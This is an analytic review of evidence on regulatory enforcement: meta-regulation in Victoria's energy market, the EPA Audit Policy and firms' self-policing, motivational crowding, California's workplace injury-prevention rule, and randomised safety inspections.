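Black doesn't recommend going back to detailed commands and confrontation. Black (2010), in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*, notes that detailed rules did not work much better in the crisis. Critics had predicted that detailed rules would do badly, so the failure of the newer methods troubled her more. Ford (2009), a legal scholar who studies these methods, asked after the crisis whether they could replace existing legal structures or only complement them. The crisis can't settle this, because regulators used both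 kinds of rules at once and most large economies were in trouble together. Banks' internal risk models allow a more direct test, because supervisors approved them and the banks' later losses can be compared with the models' predictions.

### Regulators that stand back

A regulator may also fail to use the powers it has. *Meta-Regulation in Practice* (2017), by F. C. Simon, who worked for the energy regulator in the Australian state of Victoria, covers the years from about 2000 to 2015, when eastern Australia moved from state-owned energy monopolies to competing private suppliers. According to Campbell's *F.C. Simon, Meta-regulation in Practice*, the government had no clear objectives for this change. It sometimes behaved as if the market would create any necessary rules by itself, while at other times politicians intervened mainly to be seen doing something.

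The longest dispute was over customers who couldn't pay their bills. Consumer advocates accused the retailers of disconnecting vulnerable people for profit, and the retailers didn't know what standard they had to meet. According to Graham (2018), in *Book Review*, the state's regulator, the Essential Services Commission, reported in 2004 that it had found no evidence that retailers systematically disconnected such customers. The report was politically unwelcome, so the government sidelined the commission and created a separate inquiry into hardship. Simon concludes that nobody had an objective basis for judging whether a company was behaving morally, and that moral accusations made the remaining problems harder to solve.

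She concludes from this history that meta-regulation increases political behaviour, makes everyone involved feel more at risk, and relies on companies' fear for their reputations, a fear that hardly affected them. If she is right, regulators who adopt this approach are likely to spend more time managing public controversy, and bad publicity is likely to have little effect on firms' conduct.

The evidence on publicity is better in other industries. Carrigan and Harrington (2015), in *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement*, review a study of American water suppliers that had to send customers notices of their violations each year. Later violations fell by 30 to 44%, even though most people can't choose another water company. They also describe Los Angeles County's rule that restaurants must display the grade from their last hygiene inspection. Jin and Leslie's original study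 found that hygiene scores rose by over 5% and hospital admissions for digestive illness fell by 20%. Using better data, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found no evidence that grading had reduced admissions. A large Salmonella outbreak had raised admissions before the grades began, which partly explains the original result. Publicity seems to affect what inspectors record, but its effect on actual harm is less certain. In both cases the public learned about specific violations, whereas Victorians were arguing about whether there had been any.

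Coglianese replies that Simon's book describes abdication by passive regulators, so it can't count against meta-regulation. He also says she ignores peer-reviewed research showing that the approach can work. They disagree partly about definitions. Coglianese's definition requires a deliberate effort by the regulator. Under the definition on *What is meta-regulation?*, the website for Simon's book, the design is meant to save the regulator's resources by letting it step back, observe, and investigate only when someone identifies a breach. A regulator that does little has therefore failed under Coglianese's definition but may be working as designed under Simon's.

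His reply also fits the later years in Victoria less well than the early ones. The government seems at first to have relied mainly on competition, but a 2006 state law required energy retailers to write policies for customers in financial hardship and submit them to the commission for approval. This is close to what Braithwaite called enforced self-regulation, and it's hard to describe as the government simply giving up on regulation.

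Coglianese's position can be refuted only if he decides what counts as meta-regulation before seeing a regime's results. He could define it, for example, as a regime in which the regulator makes firms evaluate their controls, reads the evaluations, and penalises firms that ignore their own findings. A regime that did all of this and still didn't reduce harm would then count against the theory. But if critics can learn that a regime wasn't real meta-regulation only after it has failed, no failure can count. Coglianese's appeal to empirical research suggests that he accepts tests with criteria set in advance. Still, a single success is enough to show that an approach can work, and a government choosing an approach wants to know how often it will.

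Meta-regulation should be judged by its results under every government that adopts it, including those that then neglect it. Medical researchers usually test drugs this way, counting everyone who was given a prescription, because a drug tested only on the patients who took every pill would look better than it will in ordinary use. Suppose ten governments adopt meta-regulation, and harm falls by 20% in the six that run it properly and not at all in the four that neglect it. The average fall is 12%, and a minister deciding whether to adopt it should use that figure unless she has good reason to think her own regulator will be one of the six. Neglect is likely, because one of the approach's attractions for governments is that it saves inspectors' time.

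Simon's theory has the opposite weakness. She borrows from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who saw politics, law and the economy as closed systems that can't directly control each other. Campbell points out that, taken literally, this view implies something like the Australian story throughout modern society. A theory that predicts that every regime will fail can't explain why some do better than others. Campbell still thinks Simon's case study is excellent and that its value doesn't depend on the theory. Graham also praises the book, but doubts how far the case applies elsewhere, because politicians intervened more than they do in Britain and consumer advocates relied heavily on anecdotes.

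### Finding violations and punishing them

Supporters of direct enforcement think firms obey the law when they expect breaking it to cost more than complying. Inspectors who spend time auditing a firm's systems have less time to find violations, which lowers the expected penalty.

System audits can weaken deterrence by taking staff away from spot checks. For example, an agency might oversee 2,000 plants and have enough staff for 1,000 spot checks a year, so each plant has a 50% chance of a visit. Inspectors detect any violation when they visit, and the fine is $40,000, so the expected fine for violating is $20,000. Obeying the rule costs $15,000, so plants obey. The agency then moves half its staff to system audits, each of which takes as long as ten spot checks, so it can do 500 spot checks and 50 audits a year. The chance of a spot check falls to 25% and the expected fine to $10,000, so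 violating becomes cheaper than obeying. The audits reach only 2.5% of plants a year. For the change to be worthwhile, the prospect of an audit has to improve plants' own controls enough to replace the lost deterrence, or the agency has to raise the fine above $60,000.

Advocates of deterrence would therefore expect violations to rise when agencies replace spot checks with audits, and to fall after a large penalty, even at firms that only hear about it. There is good evidence for the second prediction. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) found that one additional fine on an American pulp or paper mill reduced water pollution violations across the state by about two-thirds the following year, with most of the reduction at mills that had not been fined. Sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect. A randomised study of workplace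 inspections in California found fewer injuries at the inspected firms.

Deterrence also depends on information that a government may lack. To deter harm to the right degree, a government has to set the fine according to the damage done and the chance of being caught. If a violation causes $1 million of damage and the government catches one violator in four, the fine should be $4 million. The commission that wrote the federal sentencing guidelines considered setting fines this way. According to Krawiec, it gave up partly because it could not measure every kind of harm in money and had no reliable data on the chance of detection for different offences. It then adopted the rules that reward compliance programmes.

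Direct enforcement also requires a violation that inspectors can detect, and a chemical plant that will explode in twenty years may break no measurable limit today. It therefore suits the settings in which Coglianese and Lazer would have regulators prescribe a result or a method anyway. In other settings, inspectors have to examine how the firm manages the risk, which raises all the problems the critics describe.

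Researchers also disagree about how inspectors should treat the firms they visit. Carrigan and Harrington describe enforcement styles ranging from legalistic, where inspectors apply the rules strictly and fine violations, to accommodating, where they advise, negotiate and persuade. Responsive regulation combines the two. Carrigan and Harrington think any of these can suit some conditions, and that mixing approaches often works better than relying on one. An agency can also inspect firms with bad records more often and fine them more heavily, which gives other firms a reason to keep their records clean. But the agency must then judge which firms are bad, and that leaves it more open to pressure from interest groups.

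Deterrence theory doesn't fully explain why firms comply. Braithwaite and Makkai (1991), in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, compared Australian nursing homes' compliance with how likely and how severe their managers expected penalties to be. They found only weak evidence that fear of penalties explained which homes obeyed the rules. Braithwaite helped to create responsive regulation, so he had a stake in the answer, and nursing home managers may care more about doing a good job than paper mill owners do. That difference matters for an agency that wants to rely on fines, because the simple deterrence model assumes that a bigger threat gives managers another reason to comply without weakening their own wish to do the job well.

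## Do inspections and threats weaken a firm's own commitment? Evidence from US air pollution law

Motivational crowding theory contradicts that assumption. According to the theory, a threat, fine or payment can weaken people's own reasons for behaving well, so an incentive may achieve less than its size would suggest, or even make behaviour worse. The best-known evidence is *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), in which the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes arrived late and a teacher had to stay with their children. For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six centres then began to charge parents 10 shekels for coming more than ten minutes late, while the other four did not.

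Late arrivals at the six centres rose over the following weeks to about double their earlier level, with no such rise at the other four. If the fine had simply added to the parents' existing reasons for being on time, late arrivals would have fallen. After twelve weeks the six centres dropped the fine, but parents kept arriving late at the new rate.

One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggested that parents had not known what a centre would do if they were often late, and learned from the fine that the worst it would do was charge them 10 shekels. Both could happen in a company. A plant's environmental manager may win an argument for a repair by saying that the company doesn't pollute the river, until a threatened fine lets the finance director compare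 the fine with the cost of the repair. If the fine is small, the finance director also learns that the agency isn't very worried.

A large enough fine will usually overcome this effect. With a fine of 1,000 shekels, parents would surely have come on time. But a firm that behaves well only because of the fine has no reason to do so where inspectors can't see, which is where a regulator most needs the firm's own risk staff.

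Inspections may affect motivation differently from threats. The economist Bruno Frey, who did much to develop crowding theory, argued that outside intervention weakens people's own motivation if they find it controlling and strengthens it if they find it supportive. A routine inspection can support a firm's risk staff. The environmental manager can tell her colleagues that an inspector will look at the tanks in March, she may get advice during the visit, and everyone knows that competitors are inspected too. A letter threatening penalties unless the plant improves its controls gives managers a different reason to act, and they may then do only what it requires.

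Inspections and threats differ in degree, because an inspector who finds a violation can start the process that ends in a fine. American mills responded to fines but not to milder sanctions, so a visit with no possible penalty behind it might not change what firms do. Still, the theory can be tested. It predicts that firms that promise to check themselves will keep the promise more often if regulators inspect them frequently, and less often if they made it under a direct threat.

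### The Audit Policy

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected thousands of such promises. Its Audit Policy, issued in 1995 and revised in 2000, reduces or waives penalties for firms that find, report and fix their own violations. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) sets out the conditions. A firm must find the violation through a systematic audit or a compliance management system, rather than through monitoring that the law already requires. It must tell the agency in writing within 21 days and before a regulator would probably have found the problem. It must also correct the violation, in most cases within 60 days, and take steps to prevent a repeat. The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm and those similar to others at the same site in the past several years. Firms that qualify also get a loose assurance that the EPA won't refer the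 case for criminal prosecution.

Toffel and Short think the particular violations a firm discloses matter less than its commitment to keep auditing itself. A firm that signs up promises to run an internal risk function that looks for problems, and the agency hopes to gain more from this promise than from any single disclosure. Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003.

*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), by Pfaff and Sanchirico, explains that the policy is a guideline for officials who settle cases and that it can forgive only the "gravity" part of a fine, which reflects the seriousness of the offence. A separate "economic benefit" part is meant to take back whatever the firm gained by breaking the law.

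This split affects what firms confess. Suppose a factory saved $30,000 by putting off the purchase of a filter. If the EPA finds out, it can recover the $30,000 and add $100,000 for the gravity of the violation. With a 20% chance of discovery, silence costs the factory $26,000 on average. If the factory confesses, it avoids the $100,000 but still pays the $30,000, so silence is cheaper, even before counting the cost of the filter. If more frequent inspections raise the chance of discovery to 40%, silence costs $52,000 on average and the factory does better to confess. A late form or a missing label saves a factory almost nothing, so it can confess to these at little cost even if inspections are rare.

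Pfaff and Sanchirico found that firms mostly disclosed minor reporting faults. Some firms disclosed more serious violations, such as shipping hazardous waste to unauthorised sites or failing to install required pollution equipment. This pattern fits the arithmetic above, but it would also appear if firms reported a few paperwork errors to earn goodwill and kept quiet about the rest.

### Who comes forward

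The arithmetic implies that inspections should bring more firms forward, and Short and Toffel found that they did in *Coerced Confessions* (2008), an earlier version of which was titled *Turning Themselves In*. Their data covered facilities that had used the Audit Policy and facilities that had not. A facility was more likely to disclose if the agency had recently inspected it or taken enforcement action against it, or had singled it out for closer scrutiny in a special initiative. Larger facilities also disclosed more.

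Stretesky (2006), in *Corporate self-policing and the environment*, came to the opposite conclusion. He compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation under the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 randomly chosen companies that had not used the policy but that the authorities had found breaking environmental law in the same period. He found no evidence that inspections or enforcement made disclosure more likely, and concluded that agencies could do relatively little to increase self-policing. He agreed that large companies used the policy more than small ones, and that firms used it more for violations of reporting rules than for serious emissions or permit violations.

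Much of the disagreement may come from the choice of comparison group. Suppose an agency inspected 2,000 of 10,000 sites last year, and inspection doubles the disclosure rate from 2% to 4%. Then 80 inspected sites and 160 others disclose violations. One in three disclosing sites has had a recent inspection, against one in five of all sites, so a researcher who compares disclosing sites with all sites will see the effect. But inspectors find many violations by visiting. If 60% of the violators they catch had a recent inspection, a researcher who compares disclosing sites with those violators will find fewer inspections among the disclosing sites and miss the effect. Leaving out the visit that led to the discovery might not solve this, because agencies tend to go back to sites they already suspect.

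Stretesky's choice also has an advantage, because every company in his comparison group had a violation it could have reported, while a sample of ordinary sites includes many with nothing to report. If inspectors concentrate on dirtier sites, those sites will have both more inspections and more to disclose, and inspections will seem to cause disclosure even if they don't. So a sample of ordinary sites probably overstates the effect of inspections, and Stretesky's design probably understates it. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) reports that Stretesky's earlier work with Gabriel found more self-disclosure in industries and regions with high levels of inspection. The evidence favours some effect of inspections on disclosure, though its size is uncertain.

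But a firm can disclose a violation without being committed to compliance. A firm that does so because an inspector came last month may audit itself carefully from then on, or it may comply only symbolically, filing one report and going back to what it was doing.

### Who keeps the promise

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined what happened after firms promised to police themselves. They used records from 1993 to 2003 of American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. They matched sites that had made the promise with similar sites that had not, for a sample of 7,274 sites. A site passed an inspection if the inspector found no violation. A site that had kept its promise should have passed more often afterwards than its earlier record and the comparison sites would suggest.

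The main estimates use only 832 of the 7,274 facilities, about one in nine. The model compares each facility with its own past, so facilities that passed every inspection contribute nothing to the estimates. This may explain much of the drop in sample size. The results therefore probably don't describe the most reliable facilities.

Short and Toffel report their results as odds ratios, which are easy to mistake for ratios of probabilities. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 69% of inspections are clean, the odds are 69 to 31, or about 2.2. An odds ratio of 3 triples the odds to about 6.7, which means 87% of inspections are clean. A ratio of 1 means no change. The largest ratio in the study was 12.97, for committed sites in industries that regulators inspected heavily. It corresponds to a rise in the share of clean inspections from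 69.0% to 96.7%, so failures fell from about 31 in every 100 inspections to about 3.

The table gives the main results. Its last column applies each ratio to the same starting point of 69% so the results are easier to compare. Short and Toffel estimated only the last row from that starting point.

| Sites that committed to police themselves | Odds ratio for a clean inspection | Clean inspections, starting from 69% |
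|---|---|---|
| Committed without a direct threat | 3.07 | 87% |
| Committed under a direct threat | 1.43, not statistically significant | 76% |
| Heavily inspected sites | 2.84 | 86% |
| Less inspected sites | 1.76, not statistically significant | 80% |
| Sites in heavily inspected industries | 12.97 | 96.7% |

The results for inspection fit the theory. Sites under heavy inspection kept their promises, and so did sites whose competitors were heavily inspected. The result for competitors is more interesting, because a plant can hardly cause inspections at its competitors' sites. A manager who knows that inspectors visit every plant in the industry may worry less about a careful firm losing business to a careless one. The mills that polluted less after the state fined another mill also responded to what regulators did elsewhere.

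A history of violations was also associated with fewer clean inspections (odds ratio 0.32). Short and Toffel conclude that firms with such a history are significantly less likely to follow through on their promises, and that self-regulation is a poor way to reform struggling organisations. They think self-regulation can draw on the motives firms already have but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

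### Did the threat do the damage?

The result for threats is the one that would support crowding out, but it is the weakest of the set. It is not statistically significant, so the data can't rule out an effect of zero, and with only 66 facilities in the threatened group, they can't rule out a large effect either.

Suppose, as a rough calculation, that inspectors visited each of the 66 sites once before it committed and once after, and that the number of clean inspections rose from 45 to 50. The odds ratio is then about 1.46, close to the published figure. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from about 0.7 to about 3.1. The estimate for unthreatened sites, 3.07, lies just inside that range. The real interval will differ because the data include repeat visits and a comparison group, but the calculation suggests that 66 sites are too few to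 estimate the effect precisely.

Finding that one result is significant and another isn't doesn't prove that the two differ. Showing that threats weaken commitment requires a direct test of whether 3.07 is reliably larger than 1.43. Testing each figure separately against no effect doesn't show this. The same goes for 2.84 and 1.76. Heavily inspected sites also contribute more inspections to the analysis, so their estimate would be more precise and more likely to reach significance even if the true effects were identical. For past violators, Short and Toffel do report a significant difference in follow-through.

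Even if the difference is real, it means at most that the threatened sites improved less than the others. Their estimate is still above 1, which points to some improvement, whereas Gneezy and Rustichini found that lateness rose above its starting level after the fine.

Threats could also lower the share of committed plants that follow through without weakening any plant's motivation. *Turning Themselves In* found that the EPA's special initiatives brought more sites into the programme, and some of those sites presumably wouldn't have joined on their own. Suppose that 20 of 100 plants sign up unprompted, and 16 of them keep their promise to police themselves. The agency then threatens all 100, and another 60 sign up, of which 24 keep the promise. The share that follows through falls from 80% to 50%, but no plant has lost motivation and 40 plants now police themselves instead of 16. A regulator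 who dropped the threat because of the lower percentage would lose 24 working audit programmes.

The day-care study avoided this problem by counting late arrivals among all the parents at each centre. A comparable test of the Audit Policy would send the threat to a random half of similar plants and then follow every plant in both groups, including those that never signed up.

### What a clean inspection can't show

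Clean inspections are a fairly good measure of legal compliance because an outsider carries them out. They are a weaker measure of how capable a plant's own risk staff are. Staff at a heavily inspected plant learn what inspectors look at and can fix those things in advance. An inspector may also give the benefit of the doubt to a plant that has been open about its mistakes. Either would produce more clean inspections without a better internal risk function.

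Accidents are harder to tidy up before an inspection. In their 2008 working paper, Toffel and Short looked at sudden releases of toxic chemicals, such as tank ruptures, leaks and spills from overfilled tanks. A New Jersey regulator gave them an example of how an audit can help. An above-ground storage tank needs a bank around it large enough to hold its contents if it bursts, and regularly checking that the bank is sound will stop a spill from spreading. If disclosing firms really were auditing themselves, they should have had fewer sudden releases.

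On average, the self-policing sites improved. But Toffel and Short found strong evidence of improvement only at sites with clean past records, and none at sites with worse ones. This agrees with their finding on past violators. It also makes the gain from self-policing look modest, since the firms that improved were those the public had least reason to worry about. Another weakness is that companies report their own releases to the federal inventory that the study used. A company that audits itself better should notice more spills, raising the count, so a fall is somewhat more convincing than it looks. But a company that wants to appear clean could also report less.

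Toffel and Short note that most other studies of self-regulation found little connection between joining a programme and measurable improvement, and a few linked joining to worse performance. They also note that some programmes with outside monitoring or certification did improve firms' performance. They explain these results with signalling theory, which holds that observers can learn about a firm from what it does only if the action is hard to fake. A voluntary scheme that requires only a form and offers a logo attracts all kinds of firms. The Audit Policy requires a firm to pay for audits and admit to breaking the law, which a firm with a lot to hide might avoid.

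*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), the published version of the working paper, reports that firms that voluntarily disclosed violations and committed to self-policing improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. It is the closest thing to a later check on the 2010 study, but it is hardly an independent replication, because the same two researchers produced both, using the same programme and much the same data. Those data end in 2003 and come from one law in one country.

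### Rewards that remove the check

Both versions of *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* also found that regulators inspected firms less after they disclosed violations, though in the working paper the strong evidence for this, too, was limited to sites with good records. The EPA had not promised fewer inspections. Its official position was that auditing doesn't replace them, and its staff disagreed about how to interpret self-reporting. One inspector told Toffel and Short that she would be less suspicious of a firm that reported itself, while another said he would be more suspicious, since a firm that makes mistakes in one area is probably making them in others.

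Toffel and Short think the reduction is sensible because it frees inspectors to visit firms more likely to be breaking the law. In the economic model behind the idea, by Maxwell and Decker, the regulator offers fewer inspections in return for a firm's investment in monitoring itself. Toffel and Short reject the model's assumption that the regulator can see how much the firm has invested, because a firm may set up monitoring procedures and then not follow them.

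This reward is in some tension with the 2010 results. If heavy inspection makes firms keep their promises, an agency that stops inspecting those firms removes what made the promises work. The good performers in the working paper improved while their inspections were falling, so the reward evidently did no great harm in the short run. Perhaps inspections of other plants in the same industry kept up enough pressure. If so, the reward would become riskier as more firms joined, because fewer plants would receive ordinary inspections. An agency could test the reward's effect by withdrawing inspections from a random half of the firms with good records and comparing their accidents over several years with those of the other half.

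Many American states went further than the EPA to encourage firms to audit themselves. Some created a legal privilege that kept a firm's audit documents out of court, and others offered immunity from penalties for violations that a firm reported and corrected. Guerrero and Innes compared industries across states from 1989 to 2003 and found that privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, and that inspections and enforcement fell as well. Sweeping immunity raised pollution and brought more government inspections, which they attribute to firms' weaker incentive to prevent pollution. This result is evidence against the view that threats mainly damage firms' own motivation, because in that case the most generous laws should have worked best.

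*Turning Themselves In* found some evidence that state immunity laws led to more disclosure, but none that privilege did. The two studies are compatible, since a privilege could encourage a firm to look for problems and fix them without telling anyone. That may be good enough for a regulator that mainly wants less pollution, but it is a problem for one that audits firms' own controls, because the privilege protects the audit reports that best show whether the internal risk staff are competent.

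## Do required safety and pollution plans change what firms do?

California's workplace safety law gives inspectors much of the access that an audit privilege takes away. Since July 1991, every employer in the state has had to run a written Injury and Illness Prevention Program and show it to inspectors. The employer must name someone to run the programme, make sure that workers follow safe practices, and let them report hazards without fear of reprisal. It must also look for hazards regularly, investigate injuries, correct the problems it finds, and train workers for their jobs. Most employers must keep records of their hazard surveys and training for at least a year.

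The rule leaves the methods to the employer, so it is a form of management-based regulation. California also kept its rules on particular hazards, such as unguarded machines, so inspectors from the state's safety agency, Cal/OSHA, look for hazards and are supposed to judge the employer's own system during the same visit. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces safety law in states that don't run their own programmes. It had no such general rule, though by 2011 its leaders had made adopting one their top priority.

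### What happened under the California rule

A state commission asked the RAND Corporation whether the rule had reduced injuries. RAND's study, *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues, 2012), covered manufacturing, transport, utilities, wholesale trade and health care. It left out construction and farming, two of the most dangerous industries, because usable injury records were hard to get. A longer draft from October 2011 describes the tests in detail.

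The researchers first tested whether deaths at work fell faster in California than in other states after 1991. They started with deaths because these are harder to leave out of the records than lesser injuries, whose counts depend on what workers and firms choose to report. California had also cut workers' compensation benefits sharply in 1993, which probably reduced claims. The researchers found no improvement, and the state's death rate rose relative to the rest of the country in the first years of the rule.

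OSHA had predicted larger effects, estimating that a statewide rule of this kind would cut injuries by 12% and that a single employer adopting a programme might cut them by as much as 35%. *The Impact of IIPP Policies on Statewide Injury Rates in U.S. Construction* (2014), which covers 1982 to 2008, did find that such rules reduced injuries after allowing for the business cycle and changes in reporting. But Mendeloff had earlier found that the states with the lowest reported death rates in construction had the highest reported rates of other injuries. Low reported injury rates may just mean that firms don't report injuries, so the evidence on deaths seems more reliable.

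California's rule was unlikely to have a large effect statewide, because employers had little to fear from breaking it. Cal/OSHA inspected 8,000 to 10,000 of more than 700,000 workplaces a year, and the median fine for having no written programme was $140. In manufacturing, the most heavily inspected sector, the yearly chance of an inspection never exceeded 5%, so an employer who ignored the rule faced an expected fine of at most about $7 a year. Employers could also buy a ready-made programme from a vendor without giving it much thought.

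The researchers then distinguished two kinds of citation at workplaces that Cal/OSHA had inspected. Employers received a document citation for having no written programme and a practice citation for failing in a specific duty, such as training workers, looking for hazards or investigating injuries. Inspectors cited employers under the rule in about a quarter of all inspections, but issued practice citations in only about 5%.

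The first test examined the years before an inspection. If the programmes prevent injuries, workplaces that broke the rule should have had more injuries in those years. The second test examined whether injuries fell more after a citation than at other inspected workplaces. The team used several sets of records because each had faults. OSHA's collection of employers' injury logs covered mainly workplaces with 40 or more staff. Insurers' ratings of past claims covered 5,205 single-site firms, but these ratings change too slowly for the second test. Injury reports to the state's compensation system covered workplaces of all sizes, but officials thought that about a quarter of the reports never arrived.

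| | OSHA injury logs | Insurers' ratings | State injury reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a document citation | Fewer injuries than elsewhere | Lower claims than elsewhere | No clear difference |
| Before a practice citation | More injuries | Higher claims for several duties, including training | No clear difference |
| After a document citation | No effect | Not tested | No effect |
| After a practice citation | Injuries fell by over 20% in two years | Not tested | No effect |

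Workplaces without a written programme had better injury records than those with one. The researchers suspect that small workplaces, which often lacked the document, also reported a smaller share of their injuries. This may be right, since inspectors found about twice as many violations at workplaces without a written programme. But insurers' claims data, which should be less affected by underreporting, show the same pattern. Injury records therefore give no sign that producing the document made workplaces safer.

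The result for practice citations is more encouraging but statistically weak. In the draft, the fall in injuries after visits not prompted by an accident has a p-value of 0.07. If the citations had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. The estimate comes from 475 workplaces, of which probably only a few dozen had a practice citation. Failure to train had the largest estimated effect in that group, a fall in injuries of about 36% (the 44% reported is a change in logarithms).

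The draft gives 12 estimates from the injury logs, and four are significant at the 10% level, when chance would produce about one. The tests overlap, so this is weaker evidence of an effect than it seems. The state's injury reports show no effect, though missing reports and faulty matching between databases could hide a real one.

Even if the effect is real, something other than the employer's safety programme could explain it. Inspectors classed about a quarter of training violations as serious, compared with 1.5% of violations for missing documents, and serious violations bring larger fines. An employer may have improved in response to a larger fine, as American paper mills responded to penalties. The researchers controlled for whether an employer paid a penalty, but not for its size.

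### Why workplaces improve after an inspection anyway

A workplace's injury count varies from year to year by chance. Among a few hundred identical workplaces that each average five injuries a year, some will have eight in a given year. If inspectors visit those workplaces, injuries there will fall to about five the next year, a drop of 38%, even if the inspectors do nothing useful. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it makes inspectors look effective whenever they choose workplaces that have just had a bad year.

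Cal/OSHA typically decides whether to visit a workplace after a complaint or an accident, according to a 2025 California State Auditor report on the agency's enforcement. In the RAND samples, accident investigations made up between a third and a half of inspections. Managers may also improve safety because an accident shocked them, whatever the inspector says.

The RAND team dealt with much of this by leaving the year of the inspection out of their injury rates, analysing accident investigations separately, and comparing cited workplaces with other inspected ones. Some of the problem remains, though. In their backward-looking test, workplaces with practice citations had had more injuries beforehand, and part of that was presumably bad luck. An inspector who sees many injuries in a log may well ask harder questions about training. Workplaces with practice citations would then improve more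 than the others even if the citations had no effect. The higher earlier injury rates make the rule's demands look sensible, but they also make the later fall in injuries harder to interpret.

Changes in reporting could bias the result the other way. An employer who had neglected the programme may also have failed to record injuries, and may start recording them properly after a citation. Injuries would then seem to rise, or to fall by less than they really did.

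### Inspecting for hazards directly

Choosing workplaces by lottery removes most of these problems, because a workplace's past luck doesn't affect its chance of being picked. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), a summary of a proposed trial, warns that the usual comparison of inspected and uninspected workplaces can be highly inaccurate, even after careful matching. Cal/OSHA picks some workplaces in high-injury industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) used this near-experiment to compare 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones between 1996 and 2006.

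Injuries fell by about 9% after an inspection and the cost of workers' compensation claims fell by 26%, which implies that the average claim became about 18% cheaper. If firms had only persuaded workers not to report small injuries, the average would have risen because the remaining claims would have been for serious injuries. The drop suggests that inspections prevented some of the worse injuries. Levine (2012) told Congress that the researchers had found no harm to firms' sales, credit ratings or survival.

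The study is a little less random than its title suggests. According to CLEAR, the US Department of Labor's clearinghouse of labour research, the researchers knew which firms Cal/OSHA had drawn in its lottery but not which others had been in the pool, so they chose comparison firms from the same industries and regions. A few of those may have been firms that Cal/OSHA drew but never visited, since inspectors had some discretion. CLEAR therefore rated the evidence as moderate, though it considered the comparison good because injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

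The federal regulator OSHA ran a larger and cleaner lottery for inspections between 2001 and 2010, drawing names from lists of the most dangerous workplaces outside construction, which typically had two to four times the national injury rate. Across 13,251 workplaces, being selected reduced injuries that kept someone off work by 3% over the inspection year and the next three, according to Arnold Ventures, a foundation that supported the research. Inspectors visited only about 80% of the selected workplaces, so an actual visit reduced these injuries by about 4%, or 0.8 injuries. The p-value was 0.07, and the foundation calls the finding highly suggestive rather than strong.

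That figure is probably too low, because OSHA also inspected 24% of the losers within three years, so the lottery raised the chance of a visit by only 56 percentage points, to 80%. Dividing the 3% by 0.56 instead of 0.8 gives an effect of a little over 5% per visit. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found a larger effect of 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years, a fall of 9%. The longer period and a different method presumably account for the rest of the gap. The smaller estimate follows a preregistered analysis plan, which is a reason to take it seriously.

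Either estimate makes inspections look worthwhile. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so preventing one serious injury cost the agency between $1,400 and $4,250. According to the RAND press release carried by Medical Xpress (2012), most estimates of the value of preventing a work injury are between $15,000 and $50,000. Employers' own spending on safety would have to be large to reverse the conclusion. Johnson and colleagues also calculate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where it could expect to help most.

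The 20% fall after practice citations and the 4 to 9% fall from ordinary inspections measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that examining a firm's own system works better. The 20% is the extra improvement at cited workplaces compared with other inspected workplaces. It applies to about one inspection in twenty, which averages out to about 1% over all inspections. Most of the benefit of an inspection must then have come some other way, for example because employers fixed particular hazards or managers paid more attention to safety for a while.

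The Californian lottery can't separate these effects either, because every visit was after 1991 and so should have covered the prevention programme as well as the hazards. The federal lottery shows that inspectors can reduce injuries even where firms have no general duty to have a programme. But the federal workplaces were among the most dangerous in the country, so the difference between the two results wouldn't measure the effect of California's rule.

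### Sites that inspected themselves

California had once gone much further in trusting employers. Rees (1988), in *Reforming the Workplace*, studied an experiment that began in 1979 at a few large construction projects, where Cal/OSHA stopped routine inspections and let committees of managers and workers inspect the sites and handle complaints. Accident rates were lower than at comparable projects. Taken alone, this result would suggest that firms with a strong internal risk function can operate safely without routine outside checks.

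However, the agency had chosen companies with good safety records, which would probably have had fewer accidents under any system. The sites also had organised workers who could refuse to go along with a careless manager, and the agency could always bring the inspectors back. A small non-union workshop has none of these safeguards. Regression to the mean is less of a worry, since companies that had merely been lucky would have got worse after joining. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that careful companies stay careful when routine inspections stop, but none about how careless ones would behave. Similarly, Toffel and Short found that when firms promised to police their own pollution under the Audit Policy, the clear improvement came at sites with clean past records.

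### Pollution plans

Laws on toxic chemicals allow a better test of planning, because only some American states adopted them. During the 1990s, 14 states began to require plants to review how they used toxic chemicals and to set goals and procedures for reducing the risk. In *Are management-based regulations effective*, Bennear (2007) compared plants in those states with plants elsewhere, using records on just over 31,000 plants.

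Releases of toxic chemicals fell by more at plants under planning laws than at other plants. The gap was roughly 30%, but it had faded about six years after a state adopted its law. Plants under these laws were also more likely to take up source reduction, which means using or creating less of a chemical instead of capturing it at the chimney. This matters for the theory because Coglianese and Lazer expect firms to overlook such improvements when a rule prescribes the equipment.

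Plants may have already found the improvements that pay for themselves. By the third or fourth plan, staff may be copying the previous one. In that case, a state could require one serious study, or a new one whenever the process changes, instead of routine updates.

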